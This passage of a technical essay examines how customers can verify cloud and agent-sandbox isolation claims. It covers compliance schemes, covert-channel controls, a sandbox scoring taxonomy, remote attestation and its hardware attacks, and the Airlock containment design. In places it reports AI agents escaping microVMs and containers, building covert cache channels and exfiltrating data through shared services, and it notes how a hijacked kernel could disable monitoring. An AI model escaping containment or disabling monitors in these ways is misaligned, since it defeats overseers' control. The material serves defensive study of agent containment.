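NCC Group's consultants interviewed several experienced Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer. AWS showed them documents and shared its screens. The consultants read the internal documents on an AWS system and made no copies, and AWS had removed parts of one document about how it deploys software. They did not examine the implementation in depth or carry out practical tests. The review excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards, the firmware, the cards' software, physical security and any general assessment of the EC2 control plane.

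In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori quotes the main finding: "As a matter of design, NCC Group found no gaps" that undermine AWS's claims. The finding covers only Nitro's design. Redford and Kuan explain that they cannot vouch for the information AWS gave them or confirm that AWS built Nitro as designed. The finding would still be correct if an engineer had mistakenly left a debugging login in the cards' software that gave employees a way in.

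A design review can still rule out some failures. NCC Group looked for other ways staff could get privileged access and found none in the design. It also examined how AWS limits an insider who abuses legitimate access. Each operator receives a digital token that works only for specified resources and soon expires, and quotas limit how many resources the operator can affect in a given period. Redford and Kuan compare the likely damage from such an insider to that of a small hardware failure.

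NCC Group also considers whether an insider could get altered software signed and installed, and judges that AWS's procedures would prevent this even if the insider were a Nitro developer. It argues partly that employees have no business reason to see customers' data and that everyone involved has an incentive to protect it. This argument is less convincing, because a criminal who bribes or threatens an employee changes that employee's incentives. The report also describes AWS's monitoring as effective in exercises run by AWS's own attack team, not by NCC Group.

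AWS chose and hired the reviewers, wrote the claims and supplied the evidence. There is no obvious sign that this biased the findings, and a firm that wanted only to please its client probably wouldn't have listed the exclusions so plainly. The arrangement had more effect on which questions the review covered. Claims about AWS's staff matter a great deal to a bank or a government, but a company running untrusted agents next to other customers' programs might have asked about the hypervisor first.

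AWS's later descriptions leave out the qualification. In a June 2026 article about the component that keeps guests apart, Saidi wrote that third parties such as NCC Group had "independently validated our approach". NCC Group's review predates that component, but a reader could easily conclude that outsiders had tested the separation between customers.

### A later review of a different service

AWS commissioned another review in the second quarter of 2025. It covered the design of Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS), according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), published that November. Kubernetes is a widely used program for managing containers across many machines, and EKS runs the Kubernetes management software for customers.

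AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access* lists eight claims, again about AWS's staff, that NCC Group's review supported. The review found "no architectural gaps that would directly compromise the security claims". Like the Nitro finding, this is about the design, and the word "directly" means it does not rule out a gap that matters only in combination with another fault.

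Customers can partly check one of the EKS claims. AWS states that anything its staff do through a cluster's management interface appears in audit logs that the customer can switch on. A customer could compare those entries with AWS's explanation of its maintenance work. The logs would not reveal access by another route, but unlike a one-off design review, they provide continuing evidence from the running service.

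Neither review examined how the Nitro Hypervisor separates tenants. The 2023 review is the only independent one that AWS (2026) listed among the milestones in a presentation about Nitro's development. The outside inspection that AWS plans for the isolation engine could eventually cover how the hypervisor separates tenants.

### What the compliance schemes ask

Large customers ask for a report or certificate under a recognized scheme and rarely commission their own reviews. The schemes differ in how closely auditors examine tenant separation.

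SOC 2, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, is probably the report that software buyers request most. The provider describes its system and lists its controls, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on them. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, and describes the auditor's tests and results. The provider must meet criteria for security and can add confidentiality, availability, processing integrity or privacy. The criteria require access controls only in general terms, so the provider decides how to separate its customers.

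ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate means an organization has a system for identifying risks, choosing controls and correcting problems. The standard's list of possible controls includes separating groups of users and systems on a network. ISO 27017 adds guidance for cloud services, and its 2015 edition has a control, CLD.9.5.1, on protecting each customer's virtual environment from other customers and unauthorized people. An auditor does not have to try to break this protection to confirm that the provider has it and manages it.

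The US government's FedRAMP programme authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, using controls from NIST's catalogue. In its established process, an accredited assessor checks the controls and carries out penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break in. FedRAMP's guidance for those tests includes attacks by one tenant on another and by a tenant on the provider's management systems. These two kinds of attack correspond closely to the two boundaries around `setup.sh`, but the strength of the result depends on the testers' time and methods.

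Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes the C5 catalogue of cloud security criteria. Auditors report on it much as they do for SOC 2, with one type of report on the design of controls and another that also covers their operation. In the 2020 edition, criterion OPS-24 requires strict separation of customers' data on shared physical and virtual resources, following a documented approach based on a risk analysis. This is more specific than the SOC 2 criteria because it mentions shared hardware, but a provider that judges timing leaks unimportant in its risk analysis might do little about them.

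| Scheme | What the assessor examines about tenant separation | Penetration testing |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Design of the provider's controls on one date | Only if the provider lists it as a control |
| SOC 2 Type II | The same, plus operation over a period | Only if the provider lists it as a control |
| ISO 27001 and 27017 | Management of risks, and protection of virtual environments | Not specifically between tenants |
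| FedRAMP, established process | Controls from NIST's catalogue | Includes attacks between tenants |
| C5, 2020 edition | Strict separation based on a risk analysis | Yearly, but not specifically between tenants |
| PCI DSS | Permissions, settings and separation of customers | Between customers, every six months |

### The payment card industry's six-monthly test

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) has the most explicit requirement, in an appendix for providers whose customers share servers, applications or databases. The standard applies to systems that handle card data, so a provider could meet it for a payment service without an assessor looking at its agent sandboxes.

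Requirement A1.1.1 bars the provider and its customers from accessing each other's environments without authorization. The limit on the provider is weaker than AWS's claim that its employees have no means of access, because a provider can authorize its own staff. A1.1.2 and A1.1.3 limit customers to their own card data and to the resources allocated to them.

Under PCI DSS requirement A1.1.4, the provider must have penetration tests done at least once every six months to confirm that its separation between customers is effective. This was optional until 31 March 2025. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests that the provider create temporary environments that represent customers, then try to break into one from another and from the internet. The council's reason for the testing is that a change in the provider's technology could accidentally create a weakness affecting all its customers.

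Testing with mock customers avoids putting real data at risk, but a new environment may lack the optional features and old settings that real customers have accumulated. Wiz's researchers reached other customers' databases in Azure through a notebook feature. Testers who had not enabled that feature would have missed the flaw.

The assessor who decides whether the provider complies must examine the results of the latest penetration test but does not have to repeat the attack. A lenient assessor might accept a test that only scanned for open network connections, just as they would accept a month of work on hypervisor exploits, so customers need to see the test's scope as well as the statement of compliance.

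A fault can also appear between tests. A1.1.4 requires a test every six months but not after changes, so if an update broke the separation the day after a test, the fault could last almost six months without the provider breaking the rule. A related test is also required after changes. PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* explains that providers who separate their card systems from other networks must test that separation every six months and after any change to the method. The text in Cloudaware's *11.4.6 If segmentation is used to isolate the CDE from other networks* allows qualified employees to do this testing, so "penetration tested" does not necessarily mean that outsiders did it.

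The standard's goals are sometimes broader than its tests. The stated objective of A1.1.3 is that "Customers cannot impact resources allocated to other customers." Almost every shared server breaks this rule if it is taken literally, since one tenant can slow another's use of the cache. But the listed procedure only has the assessor examine customers' privileges, which would not reveal a timing leak because such a leak requires no special privilege.

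### Covert channels in NIST's catalogue

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers leaks of this kind in SC-31, "Covert Channel Analysis". As quoted in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, the control requires the organization to identify communications within the system that are "potential avenues for covert" storage or timing channels, and then to estimate the "maximum bandwidth of those channels". A storage channel passes information through something stored, such as Lampson's file locks. A customer could use the bandwidth estimate to judge whether a leak could carry one encryption key or a whole database.

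Organizations do not normally apply every control in the catalogue. NIST's *SP 800-53B* provides three baselines, or starting lists of controls, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. SC-31 is in none of them, and neither are several other controls relevant to the example claim.

| NIST control | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-39, process isolation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
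| SC-4, information in shared system resources | No | Yes | Yes |
| SC-7(5), block network traffic unless a rule allows it | No | Yes | Yes |
| SC-7(21), isolation of system components | No | No | Yes |
| SC-7(10), prevention of data exfiltration | No | No | No |
| SC-31, covert channel analysis | No | No | No |
| SI-4(9), testing of monitoring tools | No | No | No |
| SA-17(3), formal correspondence | No | No | No |

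SC-4 mainly addresses data left in memory or storage that another user then receives. NIST's discussion of it excludes covert channels, so it does not replace SC-31, which requires covert channel analysis. The high baseline does not require formal correspondence, a form of proof that a system matches its specification, so a hypervisor can meet the baseline without any such proof. The baseline also omits SI-4(9), which requires testing of monitoring tools. Without that testing, a clean record is weak evidence that no breach occurred.

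An agency can add SC-31 to its baseline, and FedRAMP adds controls to NIST's lists, so a customer has to check the list used for a particular service. The guidance reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* gives examples of when the analysis is worthwhile, including for systems that hold export-controlled information and connect to outside networks, and for systems that handle several levels of classified information. An optional addition to the control requires the organization to test some of the identified channels to find out which ones an attacker could exploit.

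Leaving SC-31 out of the baselines is understandable for an ordinary office system, whose programs aren't expected to signal in secret. It is harder to justify for a service running thousands of agents that might cooperate. OpenAI's agents built a cache channel between microVMs when the company asked them to, so an operator that relies on separate microVMs to stop agents from communicating has good reason to choose SC-31 anyway.

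### The Orange Book

The US government once graded products on this kind of analysis. The Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, in 1983 and revised it in 1985. Government evaluators placed each product in class D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 or A1, listed here from lowest to highest.

Starting at class B2, the developer had to search thoroughly for covert storage channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each one. B3 extended this to timing channels, and A1 required formal methods in the analysis. Buyers could therefore learn something from a product's class about how thoroughly it had been searched for covert channels, which they usually can't learn from a modern SOC 2 report.

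The Orange Book also considered channels slower than one bit a second acceptable in most settings and treated 100 bits a second as high. At one bit a second, a 32-byte encryption key leaks in just over four minutes, and a 4,096-byte `setup.sh` takes about nine hours. A cache channel that carries 300,000 bits a second is 3,000 times as fast as the rate the book called high.

Meeting the requirements of the upper classes was slow and expensive. In the 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation built a hypervisor intended for A1, with clocks modified to be less useful for timing channels, but cancelled it in 1990 before putting it on sale. The government later replaced the Orange Book with the international Common Criteria. Repeating a long evaluation for every weekly update of a cloud service would be impractical. Publishing an analysis of the main shared channels and updating it when the hardware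 changes seems much more manageable, particularly for a provider that already employs people to study them.

### One SOC 2 sentence and seven claims

A provider's SOC 2 report might contain the control "Customer environments are logically separated to prevent unauthorized access to other customers' data." Logical separation means separation by software and settings rather than by separate equipment.

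Suppose the auditor checks the settings of 25 customers' environments and confirms that each has its own virtual network and storage permissions. The auditor also signs in with a test account, requests a file belonging to a second test account, and is refused. The auditor reports no exceptions and gives an unqualified opinion, meaning they found no problem serious enough to require a reservation.

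| Component claim | Support from this control and test |
|---|---|
| Memory and processor state | None. The auditor did not examine the page tables or the code that edits them. |
| Host software | None. Nobody sent malformed requests to an imitated device or attacked the host's kernel. |
| Storage and exported files | Partial. The sampled permissions were correct and one forbidden request failed, but the test did not cover snapshots or files that cause harm after export. |
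| Network | Partial. Separate networks should block direct traffic between customers, but the test did not cover DNS or other routes to the internet. |
| Shared services and credentials | Slight. The storage service refused one request, but the auditor did not test the package service or shared credentials. |
| Shared-hardware timing | None. |
| The provider's own access | None. The control is about other customers. |

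Another auditor might test more. If the provider listed an annual hypervisor test by outside specialists as a control, the report could lend some support to the claim about host software. A different control might limit employees' access. A customer therefore needs the description of each test to fill in the table, and cannot do so from the words "SOC 2 compliant" alone.

Even the partial marks depend on the details of the request the auditor tests. When Oracle's cloud had a disk flaw in 2022, a test account that tried to open another customer's file in the usual way would probably have been refused, even though the disk was still accessible through the attachment command. To find the flaw, the auditor would have had to test that command.

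The opinion also covers the controls as a whole. An auditor can record a failure in one test and still give an unqualified opinion if other controls meet the criterion. The separation control could therefore have failed for one of the 25 customers without a qualification on the first page. A careful reader checks the results of the individual tests, where such a failure would be recorded.

### What auditors say in reply

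Auditors have good answers to much of this criticism. They give reasonable assurance that a provider meets stated criteria, and they do not promise that nobody can break in. An audit, unlike an attack, also gives a provider a reason to remove former employees' accounts, review its firewall rules and keep patch records all year. Many breaches begin when this kind of work is neglected.

A SOC 2 report can carve out a supplier's controls, which means it states that it doesn't cover them. Criticism of this practice is harder to answer. Auditors reply that they often have no right to inspect the supplier, and that the customer can ask for the supplier's own report. This works well if the two reports together cover all the relevant controls.

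Suppose a sandbox company rents bare-metal servers from a cloud provider and runs Firecracker on them. The sandbox company's audit report carves out the provider's controls. The provider's report covers the physical server and the network, but assumes that whoever rents the server secures the software on it. The sandbox company is therefore responsible for turning off hyperthreading so that different customers' microVMs don't share a core. If the company left that setting out of its list of controls, both reports could be accurate and clean, but neither audit would have checked the setting.

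The PCI Security Standards Council requires organizations to record which requirements each supplier meets, which they meet themselves and which they share with the supplier. It warns that otherwise each party will assume the other has done the work. It also advises organizations to find out whether a supplier relies on other suppliers. A developer could ask a sandbox company for a similar list, with one row for each of the seven component claims.

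Most reports also assume that customers do certain things themselves. Auditors defend this by saying that a provider cannot stop customers from publishing their own passwords. The council similarly holds that using a compliant supplier does not make an organization compliant. But some of these responsibilities are unrealistic. For example, an ordinary developer can choose who may download `setup.sh`, but cannot tell whether the VMM is running inside a jail. Making customers responsible for something the provider could set safely by default mostly shifts the blame to them.

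Auditors restrict what they publish because detailed descriptions of controls and failures could help an attacker. Full SOC 2 reports usually go only to customers and serious prospective customers who promise to keep them private. Providers may publish a shorter SOC 3 report, which omits the individual tests. There are good reasons to hide an unpatched flaw or the location of an alarm, but it is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that a review excluded the hypervisor, lasted ten days or included no attempted attacks. NCC Group, for instance, disclosed that a 2024 design review for Google, on how a storage service protects its encryption keys, took 10 person-days.

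The organization under review usually pays the auditor. Under FedRAMP and PCI DSS, someone else writes the requirements. Under SOC 2, the provider writes its own controls to meet general criteria, and for the Nitro review, AWS wrote the claims. In each case, an independent reviewer can answer honestly but may never be asked about what matters most to the customer.

### Grading agent sandboxes in 2026

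None of these schemes was designed to compare agent sandboxes, and in 2026 people began to propose grades for the sandboxes. In their five-product study, Andronchik and Lokhmakov based their grades on installing and measuring each product. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March, covers more products but relies mainly on their documentation.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of Coder, describes the taxonomy. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation of the running code, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. Each layer receives a score for strength:

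- 0: nothing enforces the restriction.
- 1: the program in the sandbox can ignore the restriction.
- 2: software enforces it and the program cannot bypass it from inside, but an operator could change it.
- 3: the kernel enforces it and nobody can reverse it once it is in place.
- 4: the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox, as when the sandbox has no network device.

Separate scores describe how finely an operator can adjust each restriction and which systems the product needs. The project scored 26 products and provides a program for checking the claims against an actual sandbox.

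The scale makes vague promises easier to compare, but the scores describe the kind of barrier, not how well its developers built it. A microVM gets 4 for isolating the running code, but OpenAI's agents have escaped from microVMs in tests. Nearly all the product scores came from public documents rather than hands-on tests, although the project marks the ones nobody has verified.

The taxonomy also has mechanical rules for deciding whether a sandbox addresses a threat. It counts data theft as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. A web filter that the agent cannot switch off would earn a 2. If the assessor overlooked DNS, a sandbox could pass this rule and still leak files the way OpenAI's training environment leaked questions to a chatbot.

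Scores can also mislead when users combine products, because users take the highest score at each layer. For example, they might pair a microVM that has no network filter with a separate product that has a good one. If the filter runs inside the microVM, an agent that takes over the guest's kernel can switch it off, so the filter's score may be right for an ordinary computer but too high for this combination.

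Coder's chief executive tried to score OpenAI's environment from what OpenAI had disclosed about the July attack. He gave the network layer a 2 and credentials a 0 or 1, but could not score the isolation of the running code because OpenAI had described it only as "highly isolated". The containers that OpenAI described in its August report would probably score 3, although agents broke out of them too. He also placed the package service inside the sandbox, but many sandboxes shared it. The taxonomy has no separate layer for services that tenants share, for timing leaks or for the provider's own access.

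Commercial interests matter here as much as they do in an audit. Coder sells software for running developers' and agents' working environments, so its chief executive has a stake in how buyers judge sandboxes. His article does not say who wrote the taxonomy, so readers cannot tell whether it came from a vendor of any of the 26 products. Whoever writes a scoring scale decides which features earn points, and a microVM vendor might well give microVMs the top score.

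He identifies two serious omissions himself. The taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as stopping the agents or replacing stolen credentials. Its logging score depends on whether records exist and how well they resist tampering, but not on how soon a person acts on them. OpenAI had enough records in July to reconstruct much of the attack afterwards, and its twelve-day delay would not have lowered its score.

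## What remote attestation lets a customer check

Remote attestation lets a customer check which software was loaded on the machine they are using now. Hardware in the machine signs a statement identifying that software, and the customer can check the statement from anywhere. An audit report, by contrast, describes a period that has usually ended before the customer reads it.

Cloud providers offer attestation mainly with confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the hypervisor cannot read it. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain how AMD's version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging, works.

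### From a key in the chip to a released secret

Suppose a developer keeps the code for an agent's task, including `setup.sh`, on an encrypted disk. The developer wants to give the disk's key only to a guest running the right software, so a program on the developer's own computer, called the verifier, first requests evidence from the guest.

The evidence depends on a secret that AMD writes into each chip's fuses during manufacture. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, derives a signing key from that secret. Software on the main cores, including the hypervisor, is not supposed to be able to read the key. Anyone can use AMD's certificates to check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

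The next step is measurement, which means hashing the software as it loads. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short value called a digest. Changing one byte of the data gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. When the host loads a guest's initial memory, the Secure Processor hashes each page and combines the result with the digest so far. If D is the digest before a page and D′ the digest after it, then

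D′ = SHA-384(D, SHA-384(contents of the page), address, page type, permissions).

The hash function is SHA-384, which produces 48-byte digests. This example replaces each digest with four invented characters and treats each piece of software as a single page.

| Software loaded | Digest of the expected guest | Digest if someone altered the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0000 | 0000 |
| Firmware | 4c1e | 4c1e |
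| Kernel | 9a07 | 71f2 |
| Start-up files | d35b | 08ac |

The start-up files are the same in both guests, but the final digests differ because each digest depends on everything loaded before it. An attacker who loads an altered kernel can't produce the expected digest by loading the right files afterwards. The developer computes the expected value, d35b, in advance from trusted copies of the same software.

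The verifier then sends the guest a fresh random number, called a nonce, in this case 5182. The guest asks the Secure Processor for a report that contains the digest and the nonce and is signed by the chip. The verifier releases the disk's key only if the digest, nonce and signature are all correct.

| What the verifier receives | Signature | Nonce | Digest | Key released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
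| New report: d35b, 5182 | Valid | Right | Right | Yes |
| Yesterday's report, replayed: d35b, 3306 | Valid | Wrong | Right | No |
| Yesterday's report, with the nonce changed to 5182 | Invalid | Right | Right | No |
| New report from the altered guest: 08ac, 5182 | Valid | Right | Wrong | No |

Without the nonce, a dishonest host could save a report from a good guest, delete that guest, and show the old report while running something else.

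A host could also forward the nonce to a good guest on another machine and pass back the answer. To prevent this, the guest creates a new pair of encryption keys and includes a hash of the nonce and the public key in its report. An SEV-SNP report has 64 bytes for such data, which is enough for the hash. The developer encrypts the disk's key with that public key, so only the guest that made the report can decrypt it.

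The report also records whether hyperthreading is on, which protections against known flaws are active, and whether debugging is allowed, which would let the host look inside the guest. A Firecracker customer normally has to trust the provider about hyperthreading, but an SEV-SNP customer can check it before sending any files.

The digest covers only the guest's state at launch. Asad and colleagues list several things it leaves out, including disks attached later, downloaded code and changes made while the guest is running. In the example, it therefore excludes `setup.sh` and every package the agent installs. If the agent takes over the guest's kernel an hour later, a new report will still contain d35b.

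The attestation digest may not cover even the guest's full starting state. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites a 2025 attack that used configuration tables the host gives the guest at startup. The digest does not include these tables, and a malicious host could use them to run its own code in the guest's kernel.

### Whom each design removes from the trusted computing base

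The provider's hypervisor can read all of the memory of an ordinary guest virtual machine. SEV-SNP encrypts each guest's memory with a different key, which the hypervisor never has, and encrypts the guest's registers at every exit. It also keeps a table of which guest owns each page of memory, which the processor checks when software accesses a page.

In the earlier example, one wrong entry in the hypervisor's table let guest B read guest A's page 900. With this in place, the processor should detect that B does not own the page. Even an attacker who breaks out of B and takes over the hypervisor should not be able to read A's memory, so the component claim about memory depends much less on the hypervisor's code.

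The customer still has to trust AMD to make chips that work as it claims, write secure firmware and protect its keys. The customer also has to trust whoever holds the server not to attack the hardware. Asad and colleagues point out that this is usually the company that runs the hypervisor, so customers who distrust the provider's software still rely on the provider to protect the server from physical attack.

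Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) have much the same design. In CCA, a small piece of trusted firmware called the Realm Management Monitor controls the second-stage page tables, while the host still allocates memory and schedules the guests.

A customer starts an AWS Nitro Enclave from an existing virtual machine and gives it a sensitive job, such as decrypting card numbers. According to AWS, the enclave shares no memory or processor cores with that virtual machine and has no internet connection or permanent storage. The customer's own administrators cannot log in to it by default.

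| Design | Removed from the trusted computing base for secrecy | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | The host's hypervisor and operating system, the control plane and other tenants | AMD, the software in the guest, and the physical host |
| Intel TDX | Much the same | Intel and its signed software, the software in the guest, and the physical host |
| Arm CCA | Much the same | The chip's maker, its trusted firmware, the software in the guest, and the physical host |
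| Nitro Enclaves | The customer's own administrators and the software on the original virtual machine | AWS, including the Nitro System, and the software in the enclave |

AWS states that an enclave has the same protection from the cloud operator as any other Nitro guest, because Nitro already gives the operator no access. That may be true, but an enclave's attestation isn't independent evidence of it, because AWS makes the system that produces the attestation. With SEV-SNP, a company other than the cloud provider vouches for the hardware.

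### Protecting the guest and protecting the host

Confidential virtual machines mainly protect a guest from its host, whereas a sandbox has to protect the host, and everyone else, from the guest. Encrypting an agent's memory does not restrict what the agent can send, so the agent can still make a malformed request to an emulated disk, attack a package service or upload a file.

A customer's report describes only the customer's own guest. It does not identify the VMM, the egress filter or the software in a neighbour's guest. A neighbour could be running an attack inside a confidential virtual machine that has a valid report. Even if every sandbox in OpenAI's July 2026 tests had produced a correct report at startup, the agents could still have reached the internet through Artifactory.

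Encrypting a guest's memory can make an agent harder to supervise, because the operator can't search that memory for signs of an attack. The operator has to watch the guest's connections from outside or put monitoring software inside, where an agent that takes over the kernel can disable it. Under SEV-SNP, the host can still stop the guest at any time, which is a drawback for a bank but useful for containing an agent.

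The design does help if the other tenants also use confidential virtual machines, because an agent that escaped and took over the hypervisor would find their memory encrypted. Those virtual machines limit the harm whether or not the agent itself runs in one.

### What a digest does not reveal

The digest d35b identifies particular software, but it doesn't show whether that software is safe. If the guest's image contains a backdoor, the chip will still measure the image accurately and sign a valid report. Someone has to match the digest to software that people have examined.

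Customers who can read the published source code also need to know that the running program was built from it. Compiling the same source twice often gives different files, for example because the compiler adds the date. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets the same bytes and therefore the same digest. A reviewer who compiles the published code and gets the digest d35b knows what code the attested guest started with.

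A provider could still prepare a malicious version for one customer and tell that customer to expect its digest. A public log, often called a transparency log, makes this harder to hide. The provider must add the digest of every release to the log, which it can extend but not rewrite unnoticed, and customers' software refuses any machine whose digest is not in the log. The malicious version would then have to be listed where researchers could see it.

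Such logs usually arrange entries in a tree of hashes. This lets a customer check that a log of n entries contains a particular one using about log₂ n hashes, or 20 for a million entries, without downloading the whole log. Outsiders also need to compare their copies of the log, because a dishonest operator might show one version to the victim and another to everyone else.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is probably the best-known service that combines attestation with a public log. It handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Before sending a request, the device checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers running software recorded in the log can read it. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release for researchers to inspect. Later that year it released the source code of some components and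 a tool for running the server software on a Mac.

Researchers can therefore examine the programs that match the digests in the log. But Apple has not published all the source code, so they cannot rebuild the whole system, and backdoors are much harder to find in compiled programs than in source code. Apple also makes the chips, writes the software on the user's device and runs the log. The arrangement makes secret changes riskier for Apple and gives outsiders much more to check than most cloud customers get. It is designed to support claims about Apple's access to users' data, and it would not show that an untrusted agent could not escape its sandbox.

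*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to check software that its owner wants to keep secret. Programs build and audit the software inside attested environments. Customers don't see the software, but they receive a certificate that it has a certain property. In principle, a sandbox company could show that its egress filter had passed a particular test without publishing the filter, though customers would still have to decide whether the test was a good one.

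### Attacks on the memory bus

Remote attestation depends on the hardware keeping its signing keys secret. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, so the researchers could not read the unencrypted data directly from the wires.

One attack exploited how server processors encrypt memory. As long as the key stays the same, the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. If a value at one address can only be 0 or 1, an attacker who has seen the encrypted form of each can recognize them later without breaking the encryption.

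Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, summarize how TEE.fail uses this to steal a signing key. To make a signature, the processor chooses a secret number k and uses pieces of it to look up entries in a table. The researchers record the encrypted form of every entry as the program fills the table, then watch which entries it reads. This reveals k piece by piece. In the widely used ECDSA signature scheme, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s, with

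s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n,

where z comes from the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k can work out the private key from a single signature:

d = (s·k − z)·r⁻¹ mod n.

Code that takes the same time for every key does not prevent this attack, because the attack does not rely on timing. The researchers extracted signing keys from such code inside an SEV-SNP guest. AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but cannot hide it from someone physically connected to the memory bus.

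All three attacks below involve Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Custom interposer, under €50 | The memory slots of a server with DDR4 memory | Reading and changing memory protected by SGX |
| WireTap | Second-hand electronics, under $1,000 | The same | The key that signs SGX attestations |
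| TEE.fail | Second-hand electronics, under $1,000 | The memory slots of a server with newer DDR5 memory, and control of its operating system | A key for forging SGX and TDX attestations, and signing keys from an SEV-SNP guest |

The price of Battering RAM's interposer comes from KU Leuven, where some of the attack's developers work, and the figure for WireTap comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Besides watching the bus, Battering RAM makes two addresses refer to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor treats as harmless. It does this after the startup check for such duplicates has finished.

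Chuang and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that equipment to watch a memory bus costs about $170,000. Their own setup needed tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated measuring instrument, so it is unsafe to assume that only a government or a rich company could carry out such an attack.

The manufacturers do not dispute the results, but they consider such attacks outside the protections they promise. Intel decided not to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM, though it recommends an optional integrity mode on newer processors as extra protection against Battering RAM's technique. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintained this position after the third attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company does not plan to provide mitigations.

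*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out, in the cloud providers' favour, that an interposer would be hard to insert unnoticed in a well-guarded data centre. But the attacker may not need access to the customer's server. Chuang and colleagues used a key from one fully updated Intel machine to sign false reports that could appear to come from a protected guest anywhere. If the developer's verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can buy one, extract its signing key at home and use it to obtain the key to the disk holding `setup.sh`. The researchers also passed off a report about an NVIDIA graphics processor in another computer as coming from their own machine.

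Customers can defend against this by accepting only particular machines. Intel suggests that platform owners identify which certificates belong to their machines, so that customers know who physically controls each machine. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators are adopting lists of approved processors and checks that a machine is in a secure cloud facility. *Attestable Audit* recommends a neutral host for its builder and auditor, and suggests cloud providers. A cloud provider would be less suitable for checking a claim about its own isolation.

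A lasting fix needs new hardware, because Intel has told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers changed the encryption on every write, so identical data looked different each time, but it could protect only 512 MB. Intel accepted weaker encryption in the server version to protect up to 1 TB.

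### Forging a report with software alone

In 2026 Shen and Qin showed that some machines are vulnerable even if nobody opens them. They recovered the root attestation secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. An attacker would need full control of the host's software and the ability to replace the Secure Processor's firmware. A dishonest provider would have both, and an intruder who reached the server's management system might too.

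AMD had tried to stop a machine with old, faulty firmware from claiming to be up to date. The chip starts with the root secret and hashes it repeatedly, with older firmware further along the chain:

Sᵢ₋₁ = H(Sᵢ).

Firmware at version 5 receives S₅. It can calculate S₄, but it would have to reverse the hash function to find S₆. The design works only while the root secret stays hidden. Anyone who has it can calculate the value for every version and sign a report that lists the latest firmware, whatever version the machine is running.

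The first part of the attack uses a firmware flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. Updating the machine does not help if the attacker can restore the old firmware, extract the secret and forge a report that the machine is up to date. AMD published a security bulletin about this part in May 2026, after the researchers reported it. A cautious customer would not release valuable secrets based on a report from a Milan chip, even if the report lists current firmware.

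Some customers use SEV-SNP because they don't trust the provider's software. For them, this result is more worrying than the bus attacks, because the attacker controls that software. It also shows that a valid signature can't be trusted without current information about the chip that made it, so a verifier needs regular updates about compromised chips.

### Airlock

*Airlock* (Imperial College London and Microsoft, November 2026) describes a system that uses two confidential virtual machines for the opposite purpose, to contain an agent. The agent and its tools run in the first. The second runs a supervisor that controls the first one's network and storage, and neither the agent nor the host is supposed to be able to alter the supervisor.

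When the agent tries to open `setup.sh` or contact a package server, its request goes to the second virtual machine through one of two emulated devices. The supervisor checks the request against the user's rules and carries it out or refuses it. The agent has no other network or storage device. The trusted firmware lets only these two virtual machines share the memory that carries the requests, and stops the agent's virtual machine from sharing any memory with the host. Neither can change this policy once it is in place.

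Airlock's egress filter should therefore keep working even if the agent takes over its own kernel or the host's. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and access tokens. The agent receives placeholders, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones only in requests to approved destinations.

Attestation lets an outsider check how an agent is confined. The supervisor's report identifies the supervisor's software and the agent's virtual machine, and shows that the restrictions on shared memory are in force. For example, a booking website could check whether a request comes from an agent confined under known rules.

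Airlock also records the agent's file and network activity in an outside log whose existing entries no one can change. The supervisor opens a new encrypted web connection only after the log has confirmed the entry. If an attacker later takes over the supervisor, the earlier entries remain, though a few seconds of other activity may be missing. The entries describe where data went but not what it contained, and the log combines repeated reads and writes of an open file into one entry.

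The designers had no access to a commercial processor with Arm CCA, so they used an emulator to check that the system worked and a low-cost development board to estimate its speed. Because the board imitated CCA in software, the speed estimates are approximate. The designers gave an agent 12 tasks and ran each task six times in each configuration.

| Measurement | One confidential virtual machine | Airlock | Change |
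|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish a task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
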